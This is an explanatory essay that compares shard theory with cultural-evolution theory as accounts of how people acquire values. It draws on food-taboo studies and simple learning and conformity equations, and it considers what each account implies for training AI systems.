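# Do human values come from individual reward learning or from culture? Shard theory, cultural evolution and what they imply for AI training

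## What are the two explanations of human values?

Shard theory and cultural-evolution theory are two accounts of how people acquire their values. Pope, Turner and colleagues developed shard theory in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of online essays, as part of their work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. On their account, a person's values form within a single lifetime, as simple inborn reward systems in the brain strengthen some thoughts and actions but not others. Cultural-evolution theory dates to the 1980s and the work of scholars such as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, which Joseph Henrich and others have since extended. They study how beliefs, skills and rules pass from person to person and change along the way, and their work suggests that most of a person's values come from other people.

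These seemingly rival explanations may be compatible, because each could be a correct answer to a different question about the same person.

### A child and a forbidden food

A girl grows up in a Hindu family that does not eat beef. At three, she would have eaten a hamburger if someone had handed her one. By nine, she has acquired a value against eating beef. When there is a hamburger on the table at a friend's house, she doesn't want it and the idea of eating it bothers her, even though nobody there would tell her parents.

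A *value*, here, is an influence on a person's choices that makes some outcome matter to them. Shard theorists intend this sense to be broad enough to include liking doughnuts. Psychologists often mean something narrower. Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017) open *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions* by asking how some people come to find eating a hamburger abhorrent while others see nothing wrong with it. The value that interests them is a moral one, the belief that an act is wrong. The girl has a value in both senses, but the two don't always occur together, since plenty of people think an act is wrong and still want to do it.

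*Reward* is a signal inside a learner that strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it. Inborn brain systems produce it, for instance when a hungry person eats sugar. A sweet or a pat on the head may trigger the signal but is not reward in this sense. Reward is also different from what the learner wants.

*Within-lifetime learning* is everything a person learns between birth and death, as opposed to genetic change across generations. It includes both what the girl learns by burning her tongue and what she learns from her grandmother. Every value she takes from her culture is therefore also learned, though people sometimes contrast "learning" with "culture" as if the two were separate.

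*Cultural transmission* is the passing of beliefs, practices and norms between people by imitation, teaching, approval and punishment. Kelly and De Block (2022) point out in *Culture and Cognitive Science* that whether a piece of information is cultural depends on where it came from, how it spread and what it does, not on its content. If one child refuses prawns because they once made her sick, and another refuses them because her family forbids them, only the second child's avoidance is cultural.

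A *norm* is a shared rule about what people should do, usually backed by approval and disapproval. Norms need not be laws or even spoken rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples ranging from the ban on theft to how close to stand to someone during a conversation. A food taboo is a stronger kind of norm, because people expect social or supernatural penalties for breaking it.

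If the girl refuses beef only to avoid a scolding, her motive is instrumental and should vanish once nobody can scold her. If she follows the norm for its own sake, she has *internalised* it. The empty room at the friend's house is an imperfect test of this, because someone who has internalised a norm can still give in to temptation.

### The accounts in their strongest short form

According to shard theory, the genome builds a brain with a general ability to learn and fairly crude reward circuitry. The genome does not encode concepts such as beef or Hinduism. When reward arrives, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to it, a process that machine-learning researchers call *credit assignment*. Over the years, this process produces the influences on decisions that make up a person's values. Each influence is triggered by certain contexts, and a set of influences that grew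 from similar past rewards is called a *shard*.

Pope and Turner illustrate the theory with a baby who learns to seek out juice. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a more social example. Someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile activates the joker's reward system. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to this reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. The result is a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to spend time with that friend whenever the friend is nearby.

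The same story fits the girl without much forcing. At four she pushes a piece of beef away and her grandmother beams. If a beaming grandmother triggers reward, the girl's brain strengthens what came just before it: noticing that this is beef, and moving the plate. After enough dinners the sight of beef is sufficient to set off the reluctance, whether or not her grandmother is in the room. (That smiles are rewarding from the start is an assumption, and it needs evidence of its own.)

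Shard theorists think reward shapes what a person wants without having to be the thing wanted, and one of their essays is titled "Reward is not the optimization target". On this view, a child who learned by reward can refuse to do something without her refusal being a means to reward. Shard theory therefore has room for internalised norms, and the girl's behaviour in the empty room does not count against it.

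Cultural-evolution theorists start from a different fact about the girl, which is that the food is beef. If a family of Texan ranchers had adopted her at birth, she would have the same genes, the same appetite for fat and presumably the same fondness for being smiled at, but she would eat hamburgers. Her reward circuitry cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in both lives. The difference comes from the people around her and the norms they hold. The strongest form of the claim is that this is the usual case, and that adults could have arrived at very few of their values alone. They adopt most of them from the large stock of norms and preferences already held by the people they grow up among.

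### By what mechanism, and from what source?

The two accounts concern different questions that writers on the subject often conflate. The first, about mechanism, is what process in the girl's brain made her care about avoiding beef. The second, about source, is where the information "beef, and not mutton" came from. Reward is a possible answer to the first question, and culture is a possible answer to the second. Her grandmother's smile may have been the reward that made her care about the rule, while the content of the rule came from people who died long before she was born.

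Researchers who study norms treat the two questions as separable, though not always explicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories that agree the content of norms is socially learned but disagree about the mechanism. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich propose an innate system, dedicated to norms, that infers the local rules from other people's behaviour and stores them. Storing a rule is enough to give it motivating force. Matteo Colombo proposes instead that the brain's reinforcement-learning systems hold norms implicitly, as stored maps of what is rewarded in different settings. His proposed mechanism is close to shard theory's, and it is compatible with the view that norms come from cultural evolution.

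Evidence on one question can leave the other open, as a study of real food taboos shows. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain sea creatures. Some of these, such as moray eels and sea turtles, are otherwise prized foods but are among the species most likely to carry dangerous toxins. For each toxic species on the researchers' checklist, more than 87 per cent of the women said it was taboo in pregnancy.

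Henrich and Henrich then asked 44 women how they had learned their taboos. Most named mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third named village elders, and almost a quarter named "wise women", whom the villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned any experience or observation of their own, and all of those had learned from other people as well. Yet 58 per cent of a random sample of 60 adults had suffered fish poisoning at least once. The taboos also don't seem to have grown out of individual disgust, because the foods that revolted women during early pregnancy bore no relation to the taboo foods.

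The Fijian interviews are decent evidence about the taboo's source. Kelly and De Block note that researchers often argue for a cultural explanation by excluding the alternatives, such as individual trial and error, and the interviews go some way towards doing that, though they rely on adults' memories of how they learned something, perhaps decades earlier. They don't identify the mechanism. A woman would say "My mother told me" whether her mother's approval had slowly made the taboo matter to her, she had simply believed her mother, or she followed the taboo out of prudence without caring about it for its own sake.

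Rottman and colleagues came somewhat closer to showing how children acquire moral beliefs. They showed 7-year-olds unfamiliar and apparently harmless actions in an alien world, so the children could not rely on existing beliefs. Some children heard an adult express disgust or anger at the actions, while others smelled something disgusting. The testimony made children more likely to call the actions wrong, but the smell did not. In a second study, testimony that appealed to a principle had a stronger effect, and children still held their new moral beliefs three months later.

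That is awkward for the simplest reward theory, on which pairing an action with an unpleasant feeling should be enough to turn a child against it. It is less awkward for shard theory itself. A child gives up nothing by calling an alien's behaviour wrong, but she might give up something she wants by turning down a hamburger, so the children may have acquired a belief without much of a value in the broad sense. A 7-year-old has also been rewarded for years for agreeing with adults, and a shard theorist can say that this is why she is now influenced by what they say. Shard theory also draws on predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors, which does not require reward. The girl could therefore learn that beef is forbidden just by listening, but shard theory's distinctive claim is that she needs reward before she cares.

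Crossing the two questions gives four ways in which a child might come to avoid a food.

| | The content came from her own experience | The content came from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward made her care | Prawns once made her sick, and now she can't face them | Refusing beef won her smiles, and she came to dislike the idea of eating it |
| She came to care without reward | She decided for herself that eating calves was cruel | Her grandmother told her that beef was wrong, and from then on it mattered to her |

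Shard theorists expect nearly all values to fall in the upper row, and cultural-evolution theorists expect most of them to fall in the right-hand column. Both can be right about the child who won smiles by refusing beef. If most values are like hers, the theories don't conflict, because they describe two aspects of one process.

The two explanations could still conflict in at least two ways. Many values might belong in the lower right-hand cell, meaning that children come to care about norms through imitation or belief, without reward. Shard theory would then lack a mechanism for a large share of what people value. Alternatively, inborn reward might allow so few norms to take hold that culture does little more than select among them, and crediting culture with most of the content would then be misleading.

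Food offers limited and mixed evidence about the second possibility. Daniel Fessler and Carlos Navarrete's *Meat Is Good to Taboo* (2003) compares food taboos across 78 cultures and finds that meat, though prized, is also the main target of prohibitions. So norms regularly override appetite. But their targets are not random, and Fessler and Navarrete suggest that people pay special attention to meat because it can carry disease. The capsaicin in chilli peppers directly activates a pain channel in mammals, yet about a quarter of the world's adults routinely eat chillies, according to a passage from Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* that Robin Hanson quotes in *How Plastic Are Values?*. If crude inborn signals alone determined diet, we would expect people to eat the meat and leave the chillies. Whether the accounts conflict is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ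 between values.

### Three shaping processes, and why AI researchers care

Three processes contributed to the girl's refusal. Natural selection gave her an appetite for meat, a capacity for nausea and perhaps a pleasure in being smiled at. Her own learning made her reluctant to eat one kind of meat, and culture determined which kind. Rottman and colleagues mention that Hinduism shifted from treating cows as edible to treating them as sacred, and explaining that shift doesn't require a genetic change.

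The case for counting culture as a third process, rather than as part of the learner's environment, is that norms have a history that neither genes nor any one learner's rewards control. Boyd and Richerson showed in a 1992 model that if enough people punish deviation, a group can in principle sustain any norm, including one that harms the people who follow it. The processes also affect one another. Many theorists think that life among accumulated skills and norms selected for brains that are better at social learning, so the inborn equipment that shard theorists start from may be partly a product of culture.

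AI researchers care about where human values come from because they want to know what an AI system will value after training, and humans are the obvious precedent. Developers train most current systems by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a neural network's parameters, each in the direction that reduces a measured error or raises a reward. Some researchers compare this with natural selection, which favoured genes that spread but produced people who want many other things, including contraception. They conclude that training could likewise produce goals nobody intended. Pope and colleagues reject the comparison (one of their essays calls evolution "a bad analogy") and look instead to what people learn from their own experience. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced an interview with Pope by describing shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and learning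 within a lifetime have in common. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, presents it as a research programme on how the pattern of reinforcement relates to the values a learner, human or machine, ends up with.

Culture complicates that precedent. If crude reward and a good learning algorithm were enough to produce people who keep promises and refuse hamburgers when alone, a developer who chooses rewards carefully has some reason for optimism. But if those people also needed norms built up over many generations, and neighbours who kept enforcing them, a developer who reproduces only the reward leaves out part of what made the human case work. Language models may already get some of that missing part, because they are first trained to predict an enormous quantity of human writing, much of it about what people should and shouldn't do. It is unclear whether a model that can predict the sentence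 "we don't eat beef" has acquired anything like the girl's reluctance.

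## How does shard theory derive values from reward?

Pope and Turner explain their theory with the example of a baby who comes to value juice, from her first chance sip to the age when she can plan to get more. They present this account of what happens in the brain as speculation, and it rests on three assumptions.

### What the account assumes about the brain

Shard theory's boldest assumption is that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does most of our thinking, starts out locally random. Genes lay out its regions and the main connections between them, but the fine wiring inside each region contains almost no information about behaviour until experience adds it. Pope qualified this in his 2023 AXRP interview, saying that genes do give the cortex some structure at birth and that some regions are better prepared than others. He also allowed for inborn reflexes, such as flinching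 from pain, and for a tendency to look at faces.

Pope and Turner also assume that the brain does *self-supervised learning*, the machine-learning term for the kind of learning that predictive processing describes. This learning needs no teacher, because the brain can check each prediction against what happens a moment later. Through it, the brain builds a *world model*, a learned picture of what is where and what leads to what.

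Finally, they assume that the brain does *reinforcement learning*, learning through reward and credit assignment. In this view, the brain learns its world model from prediction and its values from reward.

The claims that brains predict and that they learn from reward are fairly uncontroversial, but the claim that the cortex starts out random is easier to dispute. When Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why anyone should believe the whole picture, Pope pointed to its resemblance to modern machine learning and to a series of fifteen essays by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain. Filan replied that the resemblance is evidence only for someone who already thinks brains work like artificial neural networks. Pope then cited studies in which a simple linear formula, applied to a language model's internal activity, predicts recordings from people's language areas as they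 process the same text. Those studies support the assumption about prediction, but they provide little evidence about how blank the cortex is at birth, and less about whether reward shapes what people care about.

### From a reflex to a plan

Suppose genes build a circuit that issues reward when the taste buds detect sugar and the body is hungry. A baby happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. The circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens whatever brain activity produced the grab. After a few repetitions, she reaches almost by reflex for a pouch in the middle of her view. She doesn't reach for a pouch behind her, because she can't yet represent things she can't see.

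As her world model improves, she comes to represent the juice behind her. One day she happens to turn round and sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex, and she drinks. Because she turned round before the reward, credit assignment also strengthens turning round, specifically in situations where she thinks there is juice behind her. Each episode like this ties her concept of juice to more tendencies to act.

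Planning comes next, and the baby already has most of what she needs for it. By learning to predict, she has learned what her own movements lead to. If she happens to check, before making a movement, whether it will bring juice into view, and this gets her juice, the reward strengthens the habit of checking. Pope and Turner call the whole collection, from the reflex to the plan, the juice-shard.

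The baby acquires other shards at the same time, and they can favor different actions. If there is juice on her left and a friendly adult on her right, she gets neither by turning back and forth between them, so learning should eliminate this behavior. Pope and Turner use "bidding" as a metaphor for what replaces it. An active juice-shard makes the baby more likely to settle on a plan that her world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and perhaps less likely to settle on one that won't.

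On AXRP, Filan objected that abstract thoughts also shape what people eat. For example, some adults keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would want them. Pope replied that shards explain this well. Hiding Oreos makes sense if seeing one strengthens an influence that is weak while a woman is thinking about her week in general. She can then plan, while the influence is weak, to avoid the situation that would strengthen it. If she instead put a fixed value on biscuits and a fixed value on fitness, hiding the Oreos would achieve nothing, because she could weigh the two whenever she liked.

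### Why the baby wants juice and not reward

Although reward did all the shaping in this story, the baby doesn't end up wanting reward. Pope and Turner argue that this is because credit assignment can strengthen only activity that took place. The activity before the sip involved a pouch, an arm and perhaps a turn of the head. The baby's brain never ran anything like "do whatever makes the sugar circuit fire", so reward had no such influence to strengthen. If the grown-up juice lover is later offered an electrode that stimulates the circuit directly, her world model predicts that she will drink less juice once she has it, so her juice-shard weighs against the electrode.

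In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that training by reward doesn't automatically produce a reward optimizer. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, if the task were eating pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward.

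The argument is narrower than its title suggests. In September 2023 Turner noted that the essay addresses "model-free policy gradient" methods, which directly adjust a learner's tendencies to act, without using a model of the world to predict consequences. *When is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The baby who grabs by reflex fits Turner's restricted case well, but the child who plans fits it less well, because a learner that can predict consequences can also learn to predict reward and choose actions based on that prediction.

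People also keep learning while they act, as *Two notions of a goal* points out, whereas a machine whose training has ended acts without learning. If a woman who has never wanted heroin for its own sake tries it once, the drug triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led her to take it. So Pope and Turner's account explains well why people don't start out wanting reward, but it gives little assurance that they never will.

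### A small worked example

Pope and Turner don't commit themselves to an equation, but a standard one from research on animal learning shows why they expect values to depend on context:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the strength of the baby's pull towards a pouch in a particular place, and r is the reward she gets there (1 for a full pouch, 0 for an empty one). The learning rate, α, sets how far each experience moves V. In this example, α = 0.2 and V starts at 0 for every place.

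Her first full pouch in the kitchen raises V there to 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. The second raises it to 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36, and after ten, V is about 0.89. If she has had only two full pouches in the garden, V is 0.36 there. The pull is about two and a half times as strong in the kitchen because she has been rewarded there more often.

The equation leaves V at 0 in a park where she has never had juice. Real learners do better because they carry over what they learned in similar places. But the equation doesn't specify which places count as similar, and Pope and Turner have no general rule for this either, which matters when they apply the theory to adults.

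The equation also doesn't easily explain why norms persist without reward. Suppose the kitchen pouches are now always empty, so that r = 0. Five empty pouches lower V from 0.89 to about 0.29. If a grandmother's smiles built up a girl's reluctance to eat beef, that reluctance should fade in the same way once nobody smiles when she refuses it, but often it doesn't. A shard theorist could answer that somebody still smiles now and then, or that refusing has itself become rewarding to her. The second answer requires a mechanism that isn't in the juice example.

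### Why genes can't simply write the values in

Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that natural selection couldn't have wired most values, such as love of family or fear of death, into people from birth. He compares genes to engineers who want to build an AI that values trees. The engineers expect the AI to learn a concept of trees during training, but they can't know beforehand which of its internal circuits will carry the concept or how it will be encoded. They therefore can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI thinks there are. Similarly, a child's concept of death will form somewhere in her cortex, but genes can't connect a fear circuit to it unless its location is predictable.

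Genes can connect circuits to the senses. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so genes could connect them to a crude detector for cute faces that triggers reward. Turner rules out an inborn circuit that fires when someone thinks about cheating on a partner, notices a sunk cost or judges another person to have higher status. If he is right about status, any inborn tendency to learn from respected people has to work through simpler cues, such as whom everyone else is looking at.

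The genome is also too small to list an adult's tastes item by item. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing our inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Humans have about 25,000 genes and about 100 trillion connections between brain cells. The line counts are guesses, but the gap is so wide that they needn't be accurate. The comparison doesn't show whether the missing detail comes from the adult's own rewards or from other people.

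Turner's argument depends on concepts forming in unpredictable places in the brain. It doesn't require a random cortex, which he calls a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. He considers the objection that everyone may learn to detect edges, then shapes, then people, with each ability settling in roughly the same position relative to the last. Genes could then wire a circuit to the usual position of the concept of a person. His counterexample is people born blind, whose brains develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the position typical of sighted people would miss the concept in blind people, yet they care about others. Pope added on AXRP that people who have had only one hemisphere since soon after birth behave much like everyone else. This is good evidence that caring about others doesn't depend on a circuit wired to one fixed place, though it doesn't exclude other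 kinds of inborn circuits.

Turner first put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 4 per cent, and raised it to 8 per cent after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He then lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s dispute over whether chicks' pecking is innate. Konrad Lorenz had said it was, and Daniel Lehrman replied that it develops out of movements the chick makes inside the egg. This seems weak support for lowering the estimate, because the chick still hatches ready to peck without anyone having rewarded it for pecking.

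### Could inborn circuits reach concepts indirectly?

A critical comment beneath Turner's essay describes how genes could influence a learned concept without having to find it. Long before mammals had a cortex, animals had circuits that regulated the body, including those for fear and fighting. The cortex learns, among other things, to predict the body's internal state. So a person's concept of a menacing stranger with a weapon is already tied to the old fear circuit, because the cortex formed the concept partly by learning to predict that circuit. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but he knew of no evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract ideas, and he asked for some.

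Pope described a similar mechanism in the AXRP interview, based on an experiment with rats. The experimenters sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to run away from the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics extreme salt deprivation, the rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant.

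Pope, like Byrnes, proposes that genes build a predictor for the taste of salt. Over the rat's life, the predictor learns which things in the world model tend to come before that taste, which for this rat include the sprayer. Pope calls the trained predictor a learned pointer. When the body runs short of salt, an inborn rule makes whatever the pointer picks out attractive.

The rats weaken the claim of inaccessibility a good deal. What survives is that genes can't reach a concept at a fixed address, though they may still reach one that reliably predicts something they can detect. Pope was willing to extend this quite far. He suggested that genes might detect a state such as awe and make it more or less rewarding, and so tilt some people towards religion. (Whether genetic differences between people's values cause trouble for shard theory is the subject of *The heritability of human values*,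 and a separate matter.)

The rats are awkward for the rest of the theory too, because a shard by definition grows out of past rewards, and no past reward had taught them to seek salt. When Filan said that this didn't sound like ordinary reinforcement learning, Pope answered that it wasn't so different, since the brain is selecting behaviour that scores well on a salt detector instead of on a single overall reward. That is a reasonable extension, but it makes the theory looser, because some wants can now appear without any past reward for the thing wanted. It probably matters more for salt than for beef, since it's difficult to think of an inborn detector that would lead a child to refuse beef and accept mutton.

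### Explaining behaviour after the fact

Pope and Turner use shard theory to explain several familiar facts about people, such as why we care more about strangers who are close by. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, most people would ruin their shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that the reward for helping children came mostly when the child was present, perhaps from an inborn response to smiles. The resulting shard is therefore strongest when a child is in view, and weak when someone only knows that a child somewhere needs help.

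They explain Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s in a similar way. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 out of 40 continued to the highest voltage. Pope and Turner argue that parents and teachers had rewarded the volunteers for obedience over many years, and that a laboratory with an official in charge resembles the settings where they had obeyed. Obedience depended heavily on the setting. When volunteers had to hold the victim's hand down on a metal plate, 12 out of 40 continued to the highest voltage, and when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did.

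Explanations like these are weak support for a theory that could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Shard theory could have done so for the overall rate of obedience. If nearly everyone had refused, a shard theorist would have pointed to years of reward for being kind, and Pope and Turner don't claim that they could have calculated the figure. The effect of distance is better evidence, because a shard theorist would find it hard to explain why reward received face to face should make people care more about strangers they can't see. But rival theories predict the same effect, including the theory that natural selection gave us sympathy for people in distress nearby and the theory that we absorb norms about duties to the person in front of us.

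To separate these theories, researchers would need to compare people who share genes and a culture but have been rewarded for different things. For example, suppose a woman has worked for years on a telephone helpline and been thanked by hundreds of people she never saw, while her sister has not. Shard theory predicts that she would favour nearby strangers over distant ones less strongly than her sister does. Pope and Turner cite no study of this kind.

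Pope and Turner find it harder to explain sunk costs, where people persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. If genes can't build a detector for sunk costs, as Turner argues, then people must learn this habit. Pope and Turner acknowledge that a result from experiments with pigeons seems to contradict their account of it. Pigeons learn from reward too, so finding the habit in them wouldn't by itself refute the account. It would be stronger evidence against the account if a bird's persistence didn't follow its own history of reward. Pope and Turner deserve credit for mentioning the result, which shows that the theory can conflict with data.

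To show that shard theory can't explain just anything, Pope and Turner imagine someone claiming that people become timid near tall sunflowers. They find no past rewards that would have produced this timidity, and the claim is indeed false. Pope repeated the example on AXRP when Filan asked for falsifiable predictions. He said these were difficult to give because people's values differ so much, and that most of the theory's successes were retrodictions, or explanations of things already known. The sunflower example is weak even as a retrodiction, since no other theory predicts the timidity either. Shard theory is therefore a plausible account of many facts, but a competing theory could match nearly all of its successes.

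### Is any of it new?

Some critics accept most of Pope and Turner's claims but complain that the true parts were already known. Work on predictive processing, and older models of the mind as a collection of competing agents, contain much of the theory under other names. The critics find the newer parts, such as the claim that the genome can't access concepts, the least convincing. The bidding also has a precedent in Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*, which describes how regions of a lamprey's brain each send a "bid" for one action, such as fleeing or mating, to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest through.

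Udell's overview comes closest to a reply. It says that shard theory can be thought of as simply the modern machine-learning view applied to how values are learned. Udell thus concedes that the parts are borrowed and credits the theory with combining them. Borrowed ideas can still be true, and there is already evidence about them. If a shard is largely what psychologists have long studied as conditioning, then a century of experiments on conditioning bears on the theory, including some results that Pope and Turner don't use.

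The pseudonymous writer ErisApprentice compared the theory with that research in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024). ErisApprentice argued that the theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, but that the theory doesn't address "top-down" influences, which may make learning less local than it implies. General rules are a likely example of such influences. A child who accepts that her family doesn't eat beef can apply this at once in a restaurant, on an aeroplane and at a friend's house, without being rewarded separately in each place.

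### What Pope and Turner leave out

Pope and Turner say that their post omits cultural osmosis, imitation, moral reflection and learned reinforcers. This is a significant omission, because a cultural-evolution theorist would start with the first two to explain how people get their values. They also admit that they don't understand how embarrassment works. Someone who regrets a drunken text the next day seems to undergo something like punishment, but genes can't have built a detector for embarrassing texts, and the post offers no other account of what triggers the punishment. They have worked out in detail how a baby comes to like juice, but it is a conjecture that norms form in the same way.

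Pope has since gone some way towards supplying learned reinforcers, which psychologists also call *conditioned reinforcers*: neutral things that become rewarding because they were paired with an existing reward. On AXRP he described a trainer who makes a sound before giving a dog each treat, until the sound is rewarding in its own right. This could help with the fading value in the worked example. If a feeling of having done the right thing came just before enough smiles, it could become a reinforcer too, and it would be there in an empty room. But a sound that no longer leads to treats eventually loses its power over the dog, so something still has to top the feeling up. (Whether other people's approval is itself rewarding from birth is a further question.)

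Shard theory offers only a sketch of how moral reflection works. Pope pointed out in the interview that a thought can be the context that activates a shard. For example, a person might have a shard that activates when she notices she is thinking rudely, and that steers her thoughts elsewhere. When Filan mentioned that he is a vegan and chooses food on principle, Pope guessed that people tend to learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to extend concern from humans to animals. He said he wasn't certain of this, and he didn't explain what would have rewarded the preference. The Alignment Forum's page on shard theory suggests that shards might negotiate with one another and that this could explain why people's values change when they reflect, but it doesn't describe how the negotiation would work.

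Pope said less about culture, though more than the 2022 post does. He told Filan that people give one another feedback about which preferences they should have, and that this shapes which parts of their own thinking they endorse. He also called a person's specific religion one of the most culturally influenced traits. Neither remark explains how a religion passes from one person to another.

He also offered no mechanism for imitation. A shard theorist could try to build one from the theory's existing parts by arguing that copying adults often leads to reward, which strengthens copying as a general habit, so the child then copies even things that have never been rewarded. Neither author seems to have worked this out. The later essays in *Shard Theory* turn to value drift and the design of AI agents, and the projects Pope described in 2023 were studies of language models. Even a complete version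 would have to explain how a copied behavior becomes a value, because a child can copy her grandmother's refusal to eat beef for years without objecting to beef herself.

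## How does cultural-evolution theory explain values?

Cultural-evolution theorists start with imitation, which Pope and Turner leave out. They must first explain why people would rely on imitation instead of their own experience.

### Why copying can beat trial and error

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2020), in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, use the fate of European explorers stranded in Australia, Panama and the Arctic to argue that people need more than a big brain to live off the land. People aren't born knowing how to make clothing, light a fire or remove the poison from a plant, and they usually can't work these things out alone.

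Sometimes individual experience is misleading. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and must be thoroughly leached and toasted to make it safe to eat. A cook who skips part of this work may taste nothing wrong, because small amounts of cyanide cannot be tasted, but they do serious harm over many years. She would learn the shortcut from her immediate rewards, so she is better off trusting her grandmother than her own experience.

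Copying can also be the better choice when trial and error would work. Suppose that knowing which plants are safe is worth 10 units of food to a forager. If she tests them herself, she gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time but loses 3 units to wasted days and stomach aches, so her average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. If she copies a neighbour who is right 80 per cent of the time, she gains 8 on average. Testing is better only if her neighbours are right less than 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they have just moved somewhere new. Somebody still has to test plants occasionally, or nobody would notice when the old advice stopped working.

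*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes learning as rarely purely social or purely individual. If each generation copies the last and makes a few improvements, a population of fairly ordinary learners can end up with techniques that no genius could have invented alone.

People copy preferences as well as techniques such as leaching manioc. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite experiments in which exposure to other people's choices changed participants' preferences for foods, songs and potential partners. They argue that cultural learning brings people's motivations closer to those of the people they choose to learn from. The theory therefore has to explain how people make that choice.

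### Whom learners copy

A child who copied adults at random would copy many bad habits. In *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, Chudek and Henrich (2011) argue that natural selection gave people *transmission biases*, tendencies to learn from some people, or to adopt some practices, more readily than others. They cite studies in which children and adults preferred to learn from people who were skilled, successful, confident or older, or who shared their dialect.

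Prestige, meaning the attention or deference a person receives from others, is a useful shortcut for choosing whom to copy. A boy may not be able to judge who hunts best, but he can see which man the other hunters listen to. He can't tell whether that man succeeds because of how he makes arrows, what he eats before a hunt, or the respect he shows to a dead animal. The safest policy is to copy a lot of what the man does, so values can spread alongside skills.

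Similarity matters because people have different roles to learn. If men hunt and women gather, a girl who copies the best hunter prepares for a role she won't have. Chudek and Henrich suggest that this could be why children prefer to learn from their own sex. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, people also give others' behaviour more weight when a problem is hard or the situation is uncertain.

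People also copy the majority. Most people in a village are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so what they all do is decent evidence of what works. Even when one practice is as good as another, it often helps to do what the neighbours do. For example, a gesture that warns of a viper is useless if nobody else knows it.

### How a small majority grows

*Conformist transmission* is a tendency to adopt the most common practice more often than its share of the population would lead us to expect. If 60 per cent of adults avoid beef and each child copies one adult at random, then 60 per cent of the children will avoid it too. Among conformists the figure is higher. In the standard model, from Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, p is the share of people who follow a norm and p′ is the share in the next generation:

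p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. One way to derive the equation is to assume each child has three randomly chosen role models. If two of the three avoid beef, a child who copies one of them at random has a 2/3 chance of avoiding it, whereas a conformist child's chance is (2 + D)/3. If only one avoids beef, the conformist's chance is (1 − D)/3 instead of 1/3. If all three agree, every child copies them. Averaging these chances, weighted by how often each combination occurs, gives the equation.

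With D = 0.3, a conformist child with two beef-avoiders among her three models has about a 77 per cent chance of avoiding beef, instead of 67 per cent. Starting from p = 0.6, the first two generations work out as follows:

0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.6144

0.6144 + 0.3 × 0.6144 × 0.3856 × 0.2288 ≈ 0.6307

| Generation | Share who follow the norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% |
| 1 | 61.4% |
| 2 | 63.1% |
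| 3 | 64.9% |
| 5 | 69.2% |
| 10 | 82.8% |
| 15 | 94.4% |
| 20 | 98.9% |

After twenty generations almost everyone avoids beef, even though the equation doesn't include payoffs. The people who avoid it need not be healthier or richer than those who eat it, and nobody has to punish anyone. But the equation describes a population, so reward learning could still be what makes each child a conformist.

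By the same equation, if the norm had started at 40 per cent, it would have disappeared as quickly as it spread from 60. Conformity alone therefore can't spread a new norm from one family to half the village. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* similarly argues that if conformity dominated human learning, small improvements in tool design would never spread, however useful they were. Chudek and Henrich answer that influential leaders can introduce a norm in a small founding group, such as a band of ten people, where a leader with five followers already has a majority.

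Conformity in this example is also fairly weak. It raises the norm's share of the population by at most 2.9 percentage points per generation, when p is about 0.79. If 3 people in every 100 gave up the norm each generation because they found it a nuisance, the norm would decline from any starting point.

### Why costly norms last

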